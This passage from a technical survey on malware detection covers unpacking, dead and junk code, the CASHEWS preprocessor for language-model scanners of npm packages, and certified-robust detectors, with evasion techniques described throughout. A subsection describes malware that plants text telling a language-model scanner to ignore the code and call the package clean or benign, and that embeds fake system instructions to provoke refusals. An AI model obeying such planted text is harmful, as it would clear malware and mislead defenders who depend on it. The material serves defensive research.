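A generic unpacker runs the file without knowing which packer made it. Most of these tools, like the 2005 normalizer, look for memory that the program first writes and then executes. Tracking this memory slows the program down a lot. Cheng and colleagues collected published figures for earlier tools, which include about 150 seconds per file for PolyUnpack, 5.3 seconds for OmniUnpack, and just over 90 files an hour for Eureka.

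The unpacker BinUnpack uses the import table to find a packed program's original code. The original program can't call Windows functions until the unpacking stub has rebuilt this table. BinUnpack intercepts function calls and checks whether the program made them through a rebuilt table. If so, the original code is probably in memory, and BinUnpack traces back a short distance to find where it starts. BinUnpack therefore doesn't have to follow each layer of decoding.

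Cheng and colleagues compared BinUnpack with three tools that track written and executed memory on the 38 packed versions of the backdoor. The time limit was 120 seconds for CoDisasm and 1,800 seconds for the other two.

| Unpacker | Versions on which it finished | Seconds per finished version |
|---|---|---|
| CoDisasm | 7 of 38 | 2–13 |
| PinDemonium | 25 of 38 | 9–380 |
| Arancino | 29 of 38 | 15–436 |
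| BinUnpack | 38 of 38 | 0.09–0.85 |

An unpacker can finish running without succeeding. In one case, Arancino ran for 256 seconds and produced a file that no VirusTotal engine detected. When BinUnpack did the unpacking, between 26 and 36 engines detected each version.

In a larger test, BinUnpack succeeded on 97.3% of 238,835 packed malware samples, usually within half a second. The researchers had no original version of most samples to compare with the output, so they checked that the data had become less random and that the share of code had changed as expected. These checks show that BinUnpack decoded something, but not that it recovered the whole program. On VirusTotal, an average of 18 more engines detected the output than the packed file, which supports the claim of success.

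The samples dated from 2008 to 2018, and newer packers may be harder to defeat. A more recent test on Android gave much worse results. *To Unpack or Not to Unpack* (2025) tried an unpacker on 120 apps protected by a commercial packer. The unpacker's developers said it supported that packer, but it failed to recover the code in 86% of the apps.

Some defenders scan the decoded program in memory without rebuilding a file. *JITScanner* (2024) does this on Linux by checking each page of memory when the program first executes it. Using existing signatures, it recognized 75.91% of the packed malware samples in its test. It missed some because the malicious code never ran, and others because unpacking changed the permissions on some pages.

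### Recovery without running the file

Static recovery means working out how the stub decodes the data and then decoding it the same way in a separate program, so the malware never runs. Writing such a program by hand takes an analyst's time for every new packer.

A language model might speed this up. The security company Gen Digital built a prototype that gives a model the output of a reverse-engineering tool and has it write a decoding function in Python. Its first target was a packed Linux rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence on a computer. The approach could help most with custom packers, which have no ready-made unpacker. A defender would still have to run the generated function in isolation, since a malicious file could contain text meant to influence the model.

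### Where unpacking breaks down

Packers can defeat unpackers by breaking the assumptions behind them. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues point out that many unpackers rely on the whole program appearing in memory at some moment, in the last layer the packer decodes. They define a layer as a set of addresses that the program executes after code in another layer has written to them.

*WaveAtlas* (2015) reports that Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues found that the most common packers in malware do not necessarily put the original program in the deepest layer. One packer in Cheng and colleagues' test produced 216 layers, with the original program in the second. An unpacker that waits for the last layer would recover only the packer's own code. No general method can determine when unpacking has finished, so every tool must rely on rules of thumb.

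Other packers never have the entire program in memory at once. They decode one page or function just before it runs, and some encrypt it again afterwards. An unpacker can copy memory repeatedly and join the copies, but any code that did not run during the test stays hidden. BinUnpack recovered one such program in 0.85 seconds. Cheng and colleagues consider these packers rare in practice because they are slow and unreliable and may need the program's source code.

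The unpacker can also miss the decoded program if it appears in a new process or a new file on disk. *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection* (2025) searched 26,326 programs that an earlier study had classified as not packed. It found packed data in about 24% of those whose contents the earlier study had labeled as ordinary data. One file contained a complete UPX-packed program, but its randomness was low enough for it to pass as unpacked.

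Virtualization is a harder problem. The protection tool translates the program's instructions into a private instruction language and adds an interpreter to run them. The original instructions never return to memory, so an unpacker can't recover them by waiting for them to appear there. Someone has to work out what each private instruction means, and the tool can use a different language for each file. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues called this a separate, unsolved problem in 2015. Cheng and colleagues removed files protected only in this way before their large test, so the 97.3% success rate does not cover them. BinUnpack worked when virtualization protected only the stub, because the stub still had to restore the original program.

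Many packers also check whether they are running in a test environment, which breaks the 2005 normalizer's assumption that the environment doesn't matter. They may look for a debugger or signs of the tool recording their instructions. Some samples that BinUnpack failed to unpack exited if the mouse wasn't moving. Defenders can simulate a user, but malware authors can then check for something else.

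### Packed benign software

Companies pack legitimate programs to make them smaller and protect their code from copying, as *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations* (2025) explains. In some periods, up to 50% of the benign files that Aghakhani and colleagues examined were packed. A detector that learns to flag packing will therefore raise many false alarms. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) proposed testing for this by packing both the benign and the malicious test files with the same packer.

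Aghakhani and colleagues started with 50,724 Windows programs, of which 4,396 were unpacked and benign, 12,647 were packed and benign, and 33,681 were packed and malicious. They then packed these programs, including those already packed, with nine widely used packers and one of their own.

A random forest trained on packed malware and unpacked benign files wrongly flagged 2.6% of new unpacked benign files but 23.4% of packed benign files. In another experiment, the benign training files came from four packers and the malicious ones from five others. The test swapped the packers, using benign files from the five and malware from the four. The model was right at most 12.6% of the time, so it had mainly learned to recognize packers.

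Balanced training data helped models classify packed files. A model trained and tested on benign and malicious files from the same packer wrongly flagged 4 to 10% of benign files and missed 3 to 9% of malware, depending on the packer. It could tell them apart because packers leave traces of the original file, such as a header that records which compiler tools built it. UPX also keeps one import from each library the original program used. These traces don't necessarily reflect what the programs do.

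The models did not transfer reliably to other packers. When the researchers left one packer out of the training data and tested on it, the false positive rate ranged from 5% to 83%. A model trained on all nine packers missed about 42% of packed malware collected from real users. With the researchers' own packer, which encrypted the entire program, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, once they removed file size and randomness from the features and selected the rest using a balanced dataset.

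They also submitted packed files to six commercial engines that use machine learning on static features. The engines wrongly flagged between 67% and 92% of the benign files, and Aghakhani and colleagues concluded that the engines were detecting packing instead of malware. For every engine and packer, the share of benign files flagged was within two percentage points of the share of malware flagged. This fits their conclusion, since both groups were packed. The similar rates are still surprising for UPX, because the researchers' own model distinguished UPX-packed malware from UPX-packed benign files fairly well. An error in matching files to their labels would produce the same pattern, so this part of the study is worth repeating.

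Unpacking can also stop engines from flagging benign software. In BinUnpack's results, more than 20 engines flagged packed versions of three popular web browsers, but none did after BinUnpack unpacked them.

### What to do when unpacking fails

A defender can flag a file that won't unpack, pass it to the static detector as it is, or run it in an isolated environment. Flagging every such file can by itself cause more false alarms than the defender allows. Suppose half of all benign files are packed, and unpacking fails on 2.7% of those, the failure rate in Cheng and colleagues' test. Flagging every failure would then wrongly flag 1.35% of benign files, which exceeds a limit of 1%. The real figure could be higher, because that test used malware, and companies may choose stronger commercial protection for their software.

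Packing can itself be a warning sign where legitimate programs seldom use it. *MALET & Katalina* suggests treating it as one on macOS, where it appeared almost entirely in malware. On Windows, a defender could reduce false alarms by exempting programs with a valid digital signature. Aghakhani and colleagues warn against relying on this, because malware such as Stuxnet and Flame carried valid signatures.

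Passing the file on avoids these false alarms but leaves the detector with little more than the stub and the packer's traces. The detector then needs packed benign files in its training data. Even then, attackers can look for packers that the unpacker can't handle, so a failure rate of 2.7% on today's malware could rise quickly. Cheng and colleagues mention an online service that already tries different packers against antivirus engines and returns the version that evades them best.

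Running only the files that fail to unpack is practical. Under the same assumptions, the defender would run 135 of every 10,000 benign files, plus the malware that failed to unpack. Aghakhani and colleagues recommend combining static and dynamic analysis. But some files fail to unpack because they detect the test environment, so running them again is likely to reveal more only if the defender changes that environment.

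## Can a detector look only at the code that affects execution?

Some of a program's code may do nothing useful, even when a detector can read all of it. Attackers add such code to make malware look benign, and cleaning headers, gaps and overlays does not remove it. A normalizer that deleted everything with no effect on execution would remove this code wherever the attacker had put it.

### Reachable, dead and junk code

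Code is reachable if some input makes the program execute it. Dead code never runs, while junk code runs but doesn't affect what the program does. *Can You See me?* (Soi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2023) lists examples of junk code from earlier attacks, such as giving a variable the value it already has or calling an empty function.

This harmless program contains all three kinds:

```
1  function greet():
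2      print "good morning"
3
4  ask for whole numbers a, b and c, each at least 1
5  total = a + b
6  total = total + 0
7  if a*a*a + b*b*b == c*c*c:
8      print "a recipe for onion soup"
9  print total
```

Nothing calls the function "greet", so line 2 is dead, and a tool can find this by listing the calls. Line 6 is junk because adding zero never changes a number. Line 8 is also dead if the language can handle whole numbers of any size, because the cubes of two positive whole numbers never add up to another cube. This is a case of Fermat's Last Theorem, so an attacker could use line 7 as an opaque predicate. A tool without the theorem built in could try billions of values without finding a solution and still not prove that none exists. If it keeps line 8, it must also keep line 7 and the request for c, which serve no other purpose.

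Someone could add this theorem to the tool, but no tool can handle every such condition. Suppose a tool could always determine whether a line is reachable. Take any program P that needs no input, and write a new program that runs P and then prints "done". The last line is reachable only if P eventually finishes, so the tool could determine whether any given P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this. Identifying junk code raises the same problem. If a program sets x to 1, runs P and then prints x, the first step affects the output only if P finishes.

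Every normalizer therefore makes mistakes, and its designer can only choose which kind. A normalizer that deletes only code it can prove dead leaves in padding behind a condition that is hard to analyze, like the transplanted code in the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues. Deleting everything it can't prove reachable may remove the malicious code too.

### What analysis tools leave out

To find reachable code, most tools build a call graph, which records which functions can call which others. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (Samhi, Just and colleagues, 2024) compared the call graphs from 13 tools with the functions that ran when 1,000 recent Android apps were each run for five minutes. On average, the tools missed 61% of the functions that ran, and even the best result missed at least 40%. Tools with more precise call graphs, which include fewer calls that can't happen, missed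 more. A normalizer that deleted every function outside these graphs would remove a lot of working code.

Many of the missing functions have no visible caller because Android calls them itself. For example, when an app calls "execute" to start a background task, Android runs the app's "doInBackground" function, although no line in the app calls it.

Malware can hide in the same way. The Android malware Scylla passes its malicious code to Android's job scheduler, which runs it only under certain conditions. Only 4 of the 13 tools could trace a path to the point that triggers it. *JuCify* (2021) gives an example of a malicious Java function called only by native code, which is compiled directly for the phone's processor. A tool that reads only the Java code treats that function as unreachable.

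JavaScript programs can also compute a function's name while running, then look up the function by that name and call it. According to *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (2022), the call-graph builder in the analysis system CodeQL doesn't handle this kind of lookup.

### How CASHEWS shortens JavaScript files

Security companies increasingly use large language models to look for malware in npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. A model can process only a limited number of tokens (words or parts of words) at once, and the operator pays for each one. Attackers exploit both constraints. In June 2026, a compromised version of the package ai-sdk-ollama, which had over 100,000 weekly downloads, stored its malicious code as a list of 1,338,787 numbers. The file was 4.5 megabytes, and detectors often skip files that large.

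Padding can help an attacker even when the file fits within the model's input limit. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) examined five factors that might affect how well models identify the malicious parts of a package, including model size and prompt wording. Only code complexity was meaningfully associated with performance, and longer packages were harder to analyze.

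*CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) describes a preprocessor that shortens JavaScript files before a language model reads them. It first decodes disguised code, repeating this for up to 20 rounds because one disguise often covers another. For example, an attacker might write code in Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and then cut the text into pieces. The first round joins the pieces, and the second decodes the result. Some strings can be decoded only with the file's own setup code, so the preprocessor runs that code in an isolated environment with a time limit.

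CASHEWS next splits the file into units. JavaScript developers often use a bundler, a program that merges their code and the libraries it needs into a single file. CASHEWS separates the original modules using the markers that six common bundlers leave. It also turns any string that contains valid JavaScript into its own unit.

CASHEWS then removes functions and classes that it can't reach from the file's starting points. The starting points include the code that runs when the file loads and anything the file makes available to other programs. They also include every definition that contains a sensitive operation, such as sending data over the network, running a command or writing a file. A function that sends data therefore stays in the file even if nothing calls it.

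CASHEWS then slices the code. It works backward from the sensitive operations and from whatever the file makes available to other programs, and keeps only the statements that may affect them. If a program reads a password, stores it in a variable and sends the variable to a website, CASHEWS keeps all three statements. It can remove code that only draws a progress bar. If a call could refer to several functions, CASHEWS keeps them all.

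Slicing can avoid some of the difficulty with reachability. In the pseudocode above, printing a recipe isn't a sensitive operation, so a slicer could drop line 8 without knowing whether the condition is ever true. But if line 8 sent a harmless message over the network, the slicer would have to keep it.

Finally, CASHEWS replaces long names with short ones, such as "var_1", and cuts the middle out of long strings and lists. It keeps the first 48 and last 8 characters of a long web address because the site's name may be evidence.

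### Text addressed to the model

Some malware contains text meant for the language model that will inspect it. StepSecurity (2026) found an example in compromised versions of several Python packages, including ensmallen, in June 2026. A JavaScript file in these packages opened with instructions for any language model to ignore the code below and report the package as clean.

Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* quotes a report on spyware that begins with a long comment containing fake system instructions and material about nuclear and biological weapons, apparently meant to make an AI model refuse to continue. JavaScript ignores the comment when the code runs, but a model given the raw file reads it first.

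CASHEWS deletes all comments, so it returns the same output whatever a comment contains. This is safe unless a program reads its own source code. Strings and names are harder to clean because the program may use them. CASHEWS only shortens the long ones, so a short instruction can survive. In one of the paper's examples, a string that tells the model to call the package benign keeps its first word, "Ignore", and its last, "benign".

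The trick mainly threatens systems that give a file to a language model before doing anything else. SC Media's *mini shai hulud hades variant affects 23 pypi package versions* quotes researchers at Socket, a company that scans packages for malware, who point out that conventional pattern matching and behavioral rules still work.

### What the CASHEWS test measured

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues collected 4,884 JavaScript files, half of them malicious, from npm packages published between January 2025 and July 2026. Their main test used the 512 files with more than 25,000 tokens, of which 166 were malicious. They tried two types of detector, each with three language models. One prompts the model once for a verdict. The other, SocketAI, has the model write a report, criticize it and then select the best version.

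If a file was still too large after shortening, the detector read only the three units with the most sensitive operations and sources of sensitive data. The table shows the results with and without this fallback. Files that a detector couldn't read counted as benign.

| Detector and model | Files read, original → with fallback | Malware missed, original | Malware missed, shortened | Malware missed, with fallback |
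|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, GPT-5 nano | 69.5% → 100% | 36.7% | 27.7% | 21.1% |
| Single prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.7% → 100% | 34.9% | 26.5% | 19.3% |
| Single prompt, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69.7% → 100% | 34.3% | 24.1% | 15.7% |
| SocketAI, GPT-5 nano | 69.1% → 98.8% | 30.1% | 21.1% | 16.3% |
| SocketAI, GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.7% → 99.4% | 28.3% | 22.3% | 20.5% |
| SocketAI, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69.1% → 100% | 40.4% | 29.5% | 22.3% |

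The largest improvement was 18.6 percentage points, with one detector missing 26 malicious files instead of 57. The share of benign files wrongly flagged rose by at most 1.7 points, from 1.2% to 2.9%.

Most of the improvement probably came from reading files that the detectors had previously skipped. Without the fallback, shortening reduced misses across the six rows by 89. In the paper's comparison of verdicts on the same files before and after shortening, the detectors corrected 43 misses but made 31 new ones, a net gain of only 12. This comparison apparently covers only files that the detectors could read both times. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues didn't test the obvious alternative of giving the model a large file in pieces.

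Decoding did help with some files. One detector first described a disguised file as probably a legitimate Google Ads library. After CASHEWS decoded it, the detector recognized that the file sent system information and license credentials to an outside address.

All four authors list Socket as an affiliation. The company funded the work, and its staff labeled the packages and helped the researchers connect CASHEWS to its scanner. An independent test would be useful, especially one with labels from another source.

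### Why slicing contributed so little

Slicing changed only 27.3% of the large files, with a median size reduction of 0.6%. Shortening names, strings and lists affected 91.8% of the files, with a median reduction of 19.3%. In files where CASHEWS found units, reading only the top three reduced the size by a median of 43.3%. These figures measure size, not detection, but they suggest the results depended little on identifying the code that affects execution.

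Slicing had so little effect partly because CASHEWS often keeps the original code to avoid losing evidence. It does so in any of these cases:

- The file has more than 256 units or its structure is too large or too deeply nested to analyze within fixed limits.
- CASHEWS finds no sensitive operation, which may mean that the malware uses one missing from its list.
- The code leading to a sensitive operation can run text as a program, so the full code isn't available in advance.
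- That code depends on another file, which CASHEWS hasn't analyzed.
- The slice would drop an operation that receives sensitive data, such as the program's environment settings, which often contain passwords.

The size and complexity limits alone prevented slicing in 239 of the 512 large files, which were the files that most needed shortening. Those 239 included 63 of the 166 malicious large files.

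A detector could also treat these cases as a warning sign. In the full collection, CASHEWS found code that could run text as a program on a path to a sensitive operation in 205 malicious files and 28 benign ones. Flagging every such file, however, would wrongly flag about 1% of the benign files.

Reading only three units also risks missing the malicious one. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues found that some malware escaped detection because the malicious unit ranked fourth. The ranking counts sensitive operations and data sources, so an ordinary networking library can outrank a short piece of malware that steals one password. Reading more units would reduce this risk but cost more. Even with three units, the cost of running the single-prompt detector with GPT-5.6 Luna on the 512 files rose from $6.26 to $12.07, because it now had to read the files it had previously skipped.

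CASHEWS can also make detection worse when files are short enough to read in full. Across all 4,884 files, SocketAI with GPT-5 nano missed 10.5% of the malware when given the original files and 14.4% when given the versions shortened by CASHEWS. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues conclude that CASHEWS is mainly suited to large files.

The CASHEWS paper does not test the system against attackers who adapt to it, but it discusses what they might do. For example, malware could use an operation missing from the slicer's list while harmless code in the same file uses a listed one. The slicer would then keep the harmless code and drop the malware. An attacker could also place code in the middle of a long string, where shortening would remove it, or design a file to waste processing time. The fixed limits address only the attack on processing time.

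### A slicer that removes more

Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025) deleted much more code in *Leveraging Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection*. Their slicer keeps only the paths along which data can travel from a source, such as a file or an environment setting, to a sensitive operation. It reduced the median package size from 3,594 tokens to 228. The slices kept 73.7% of the lines with sensitive operations or data sources in malicious packages and 9.4% of those in benign packages.

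A language model detected 72.9% of the malware when it read the slicer's output, compared with 55.5% when it read the full code in 500-token pieces. But these results exclude the 44% of malicious packages and 67% of benign ones for which the slicer returned nothing, mostly because the code built its function calls while running. Counting the excluded malware as missed would lower the 72.9% detection rate to about 41%. The paper also reports an accuracy of 87.04%, but its other figures imply roughly 83%.

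Nguyen and colleagues recommend running packages with empty slices in an isolated environment or decoding them first. CASHEWS decodes before slicing and returns the original code if the slice is empty, so it loses less evidence but also removes less padding.

### Dead and junk code in Android apps

Soi and colleagues measured how much useless code helps Android malware evade a neural-network detector that reads the sequence of instruction types in an app. They altered about 1,000 malicious apps in three ways. The simplest change added no-operation instructions, which do nothing. The second added arithmetic instructions that an optimizer chose for their effect on the detector. The third also added a condition that is never true.

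| Added code | Malware detected |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| No-operation instructions | 45% |
| Junk arithmetic | 24% |
| Arithmetic with a condition that is never true | 38% |

The figure for no-operation instructions comes from the paper's results table because the paper's text mistakenly repeats the scores for unaltered apps. The researchers ran about 30% of the altered apps for one minute each to check that they still worked.

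Inserting no-operation instructions is the clearest example here of a reusable transformation, because an attacker can add the same instruction to any app. It is also the easiest to undo, since a normalizer can delete all of these instructions.

The other two changes need only slightly more analysis, at least in Soi and colleagues' printed examples. The added arithmetic stores its result in a register, and the original code overwrites that result before anything reads it. The false condition sets a register to 1 and then checks whether it is 0. Compilers routinely recognize both patterns, so a normalizer could too. Soi and colleagues didn't test the detector with such a normalizer, and an attacker could respond with a condition that is harder to resolve.

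Some published attacks are already designed to avoid pruning. The attack in *Black-box Adversarial Example Attack towards FCG Based Android Malware Detection* (2023) avoids adding functions that nothing calls, because a tool for removing unreachable code would find them. It adds calls between functions instead.

*Problem-Space Evasion Attacks in the Android OS* (Berger, Dvir and Hajaj, 2022) surveyed attacks published between 2012 and 2022. Most of these attacks only inserted content, and some insertions were predictable enough for a tool to find and remove. Most of the studies never checked whether the altered apps still worked, so some reported successes may involve broken malware.

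### Which parts of an app antivirus engines respond to

A normalizer that keeps only the code that affects execution will help most if detectors base their verdicts on that code. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* by removing parts of apps and submitting the modified apps to VirusTotal. Emptying the Java and Kotlin functions, which contain most of an app's own code, reduced the average number of engines that flagged an app by 53.5%. Removing native code reduced it by 25.2%, and removing settings from the app's configuration file reduced it by 23.5%.

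Part of each drop came from signing the app again, which any change to an Android app requires. A new self-made signature alone reduced detections by 18.5%. The engines therefore seem to rely much more on Java and Kotlin code than on the other two parts.

Meng and colleagues also divided 150 malicious apps into groups of connected classes, the units in which programmers organize Java code. They tested each group after removing the code from the others, and found that about 20% of the groups accounted for about 70% of the detections. This suggests that a detector could ignore much of an app and lose few detections, if there were a way to tell which parts to keep. But the experiment only shows which code engines flag as malicious, and they can flag code that never runs.

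### When running the program works better

Running a program can identify reachable code that static analysis misses. A function that runs is reachable, even if the program computed its name at run time or Android called it without a visible instruction in the app. A defender can therefore use a test run to restore functions that a static tool would delete. A run can also reveal code that a program downloads or decodes, including the contents of a packed file.

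A short test leaves most of a program unexecuted. In tests by Samhi and colleagues, an average of 8% of an app's functions ran, and the median was 4%. A normalizer that kept only the code that ran would delete most of a typical app, including features that need a password or a particular sequence of taps.

Malware can also wait for an event that the test doesn't produce. Meng and colleagues built apps that contained no malicious code but downloaded known malware when they started. Over seven days, only one engine flagged these apps. The researchers then built 1,000 apps that downloaded malware only after one of ten events, such as an incoming text message. No engine flagged any of them, and for five of the ten events, the researchers saw no sign that anyone had triggered the download. Some scanners may have run the apps offline, which the researchers couldn't have observed.

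## Is it better to make the detector insensitive to added content?

A normalizer should clear a region only if the program doesn't use it. When a defender can't establish this, as with an injected section or an extra import, they can leave the content in the file and limit its effect on the verdict. Some detectors let added content push the score in only one direction, and others are designed to keep the same verdict when changes stay under a certain number of bytes. A defender can also train a detector on altered malware.

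### Why added content can't fool a monotonic model

In a monotonic model, adding a feature never lowers the malware score. Let S be the features of a malicious program, A the features that an attacker adds, f the score and τ the detection threshold. Then

f(S ∪ A) ≥ f(S), because adding features never lowers the score

f(S) ≥ τ, because the detector caught the original program

so f(S ∪ A) ≥ τ and the altered program is caught too. This holds however much the attacker adds and however well they know the model.

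The proof doesn't cover a program that loses a feature, so an attacker may still succeed by replacing one function with an equivalent, as in the earlier CreateFile example.

The detector must also use features that added content cannot lower. Gimenez and colleagues point out that histograms do not meet this requirement. If 100 of a file's 1,000 bytes are zeros, adding 1,000 other bytes reduces the share of zeros from 10% to 5%. A model that treats zeros as a sign of malware would then give the file a lower score, even though the model is monotonic in its inputs.

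Gimenez and colleagues compared the EMBER features, which include such histograms, with 40 features they chose because an attacker without the source code would struggle to reduce them. The 40 include the number of sections and the number of imported functions. They ran eight attacks on 200 malware samples that each model had detected, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC) on unaltered files and the share of samples that the detector still caught under all eight attacks.

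| Model | AUC, EMBER features | Still detected, EMBER features | AUC, 40 features | Still detected, 40 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% | 76.2% | 100% |
| Neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 100% |
| Monotonic neural network | 87.4% | 71.5% | 69.0% | 100% |

On the EMBER features, making a model monotonic lowered its accuracy and robustness. On the 40 chosen features, no attack fooled the monotonic models, but the ordinary models were almost as robust and much more accurate. Most of the robustness therefore came from the choice of features. However, the ordinary models' robustness is unproven, and an attacker with more than a minute per attempt might fool them more often.

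### Non-negative raw-byte networks

MalConv, the raw-byte network described earlier, is already close to monotonic, because appended bytes can raise its filters' largest responses but not lower them. In 2018, William Fleshman and colleagues went further by forbidding negative weights in the last layer, so a higher response can only raise the malware score.

This only works if the network has a single output. Some versions have one output for "malware" and another for "benign", and the verdict depends on the difference between them. If a response has a weight of 1 in the malware output and 3 in the benign output, neither weight is negative, but raising the response still favors "benign". Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) report in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* that the non-negative MalConv released for a public competition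 had this flaw. They could not replicate the original results and left the model out of their experiments.

*DRSM* (Saha, Wang et al., 2023) reports that the non-negative network is 88.36% accurate and that some attacks still fool it. One likely reason is that MalConv reads the file in fixed windows of 500 bytes. Inserting 100 bytes near the start of a file shifts everything after them, so the windows no longer contain the same bytes and their responses can fall. Enough inserted content could also push the malicious code past the network's length limit. The guarantee therefore covers appended content but not every insertion.

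### What monotonicity costs

A monotonic model can't use any feature as evidence that a program is benign, which makes it less accurate. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* reports that an earlier monotonic classifier for Windows programs lost 13% of its detection rate on newer files.

Herzog and colleagues compared monotonic detectors with 11 ordinary baseline detectors on 224,965 Android apps from Google Play. They trained the detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and measured performance from July 2022 to December 2024. The attacker could add up to 100 pieces of code taken from benign apps. No attack fooled a monotonic detector. An attacker who knew the model evaded ten of the baselines at least 95.7% of the time and the other one 64.4% of the time.

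The table compares F1 scores on unaltered apps. MalSets is Herzog and colleagues' own design.

| Type of detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotonic | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5% | 23.6% | About 23% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% | About 37% |
| Neural network on a fixed feature list | 37.5% | 13.1% | About 65% |
| MalSets | 48.1% | 38.4% | About 20% |

MalSets converts the name of each feature into a vector, passes each vector through a small network, and keeps the largest value in every position. A weighted sum of these values gives the score. Adding a feature can't lower a maximum, so only the final weights have to be non-negative to keep added features from lowering the score. Without that constraint, the attacker who knew the model still evaded the detector 96.5% of the time.

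MalSets can also process feature names that didn't exist when it was trained. This matters because if a benign app contains all of a malware sample's features, a monotonic model must score the app at least as high as the malware. Herzog and colleagues report that this problem affects 32% of malware when the detector uses only 10,000 selected features, but 3% when it uses all available features. The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who remove malicious features without breaking the malware.

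Weaker requirements may reduce accuracy less. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) proposes one that covers files the model already considers malicious with high confidence, such as 98%, but not borderline files. For the files it covers, changing any single feature that is easy to alter must not produce a benign verdict.

### Randomized deletion

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) protects MalConv by deleting most of each file at random. The detector makes many copies of a file, deletes each byte in each copy with probability p, classifies what is left of each copy, and returns the majority verdict.

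Suppose the network labels a share μ of the original malware's copies as malicious, and an attacker inserts n bytes. In a share pⁿ of the new copies, random deletion removes every inserted byte, and these copies look just like copies of the original. At least pⁿ · μ of all copies therefore still receive a malicious verdict, and the attack fails as long as

pⁿ · μ > 1/2

With p = 0.995 and a unanimous vote (μ = 1), inserting up to 138 bytes cannot change the verdict, since 0.995¹³⁸ is about 0.501. For any mixture of r inserted, deleted or replaced bytes, Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound of μ − 1 + pʳ, which gives the same 138-byte limit when the vote is unanimous.

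At this deletion rate, the median file in their main test had a guarantee of 137 bytes. That is almost the maximum, so a better network would hardly extend it. A higher deletion rate would, but the network then sees less of the program:

| Share of bytes deleted | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | None |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
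| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |

Moving the decision threshold to favor "malware" raised the median guarantee for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without changing the accuracy. On a second dataset, deleting 99% of bytes reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%. The guarantees are also statistical, because the detector can't check every possible deletion. It estimates μ from a sample, with a small, preset chance that the estimate is too high.

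These guarantees cover small header edits but not injected sections. The median guarantee is 137 bytes, while any non-empty section in a file with 512-byte alignment takes up at least 512 bytes on disk. Even with its strongest size penalty, GAMMA, the section-injection attack described earlier, added an average of 356 KB per file against EMBER, roughly 2,600 times the median guarantee.

A detector can still resist attacks that make more edits than its guarantee covers. Huang and colleagues tried six published attacks without limiting the number of edits, and four of them evaded the protected network less often than the ordinary one. The evasion rate for displacement, which moves code to a new section, fell by 20 percentage points.

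### Chunk voting

Gibert and colleagues divide a file into chunks of equal size, classify each chunk separately and take a majority vote, with ties counting as malware. Before dividing the file, they pad the headers and each section with zeros so that every section starts a new chunk. Content injected between sections then adds new chunks but doesn't shift the bytes in the existing ones.

Take a padded malicious file of 51,200 bytes, divided into 100 chunks of 512 bytes. Suppose 80 chunks vote "malware" and 20 vote "benign". If the attacker injects k chunks and all of them vote "benign", the verdict stays "malware" as long as

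80 ≥ 20 + k

The attacker can therefore inject 60 chunks, or 30,720 bytes, without success. At 61 chunks, the vote is 81 to 80 for "benign".

Overwriting existing bytes is more effective for the attacker, because each changed vote moves from malware to benign. If k votes change, the file is still detected when 80 − k ≥ 20 + k, so detection survives up to 30 changed votes. A continuous stretch of 14,848 bytes is as long as 29 chunks but can touch 30 if it starts in the middle of one, so the file is still detected after any single stretch of up to that length is overwritten.

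A new section also needs an entry in the section table, which changes at least one header chunk. If that chunk's vote switches from "malware" to "benign", the count starts at 79 to 21, and the file can withstand only 58 injected chunks instead of 60. Gibert and colleagues' formula allows one extra vote for a chunk that the attacker partly changes, but a switched vote narrows the margin by two. Their certified limit for injected sections can therefore be one chunk too high.

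Even if every chunk of a malicious file is classified as malicious, adding about the same amount of benign content can change the majority vote. The table shows this limit in test results for MalConv with 512-byte chunks. It gives the share of files classified both correctly and with a guarantee, with the size of the change given as a percentage of the original file.

| Size of change | Guaranteed against insertion | Guaranteed against overwriting |
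|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.83% | 95.36% |
| 10% | 94.94% | 93.49% |
| 20% | 93.68% | 88.21% |
| 40% | 88.49% | 62.49% |
| 50% | 85.57% | 0% |
| 90% | 43.06% | Not tested |
| 100% | 0% | Not tested |

These guarantees are far larger than those of randomized deletion, and they don't depend on sampling. Accuracy on unaltered files is slightly lower, at 96.06% compared with 96.96% for ordinary MalConv. But the guarantees assume that the attacker changes one continuous stretch of the file, and they cover less total change when the attacker makes several separate changes.

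Gibert and colleagues also ran attacks directly on 500 malware samples. A limited version of GAMMA, with ten injected sections, reduced ordinary MalConv's detection rate from 94.2% to 26.2%. The chunk-voting version's rate fell only from 96.8% to 96.2%. A combination of header shifts, enlarged gaps, new sections and an overlay left detection rates at 33.0% for ordinary MalConv, 66.0% with randomized deletion and 85.2% with chunk voting.

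The files in this test were no larger than one megabyte, and the attacker had only 50 rounds of search. An attacker who can add several megabytes can outvote the original content of any of these files. With a monotonic model, the amount of added content does not matter. Voting only forces the attacker to add more, but it also gives some protection against replaced bytes, which monotonicity does not.

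### Training on attacks and learned cleaning

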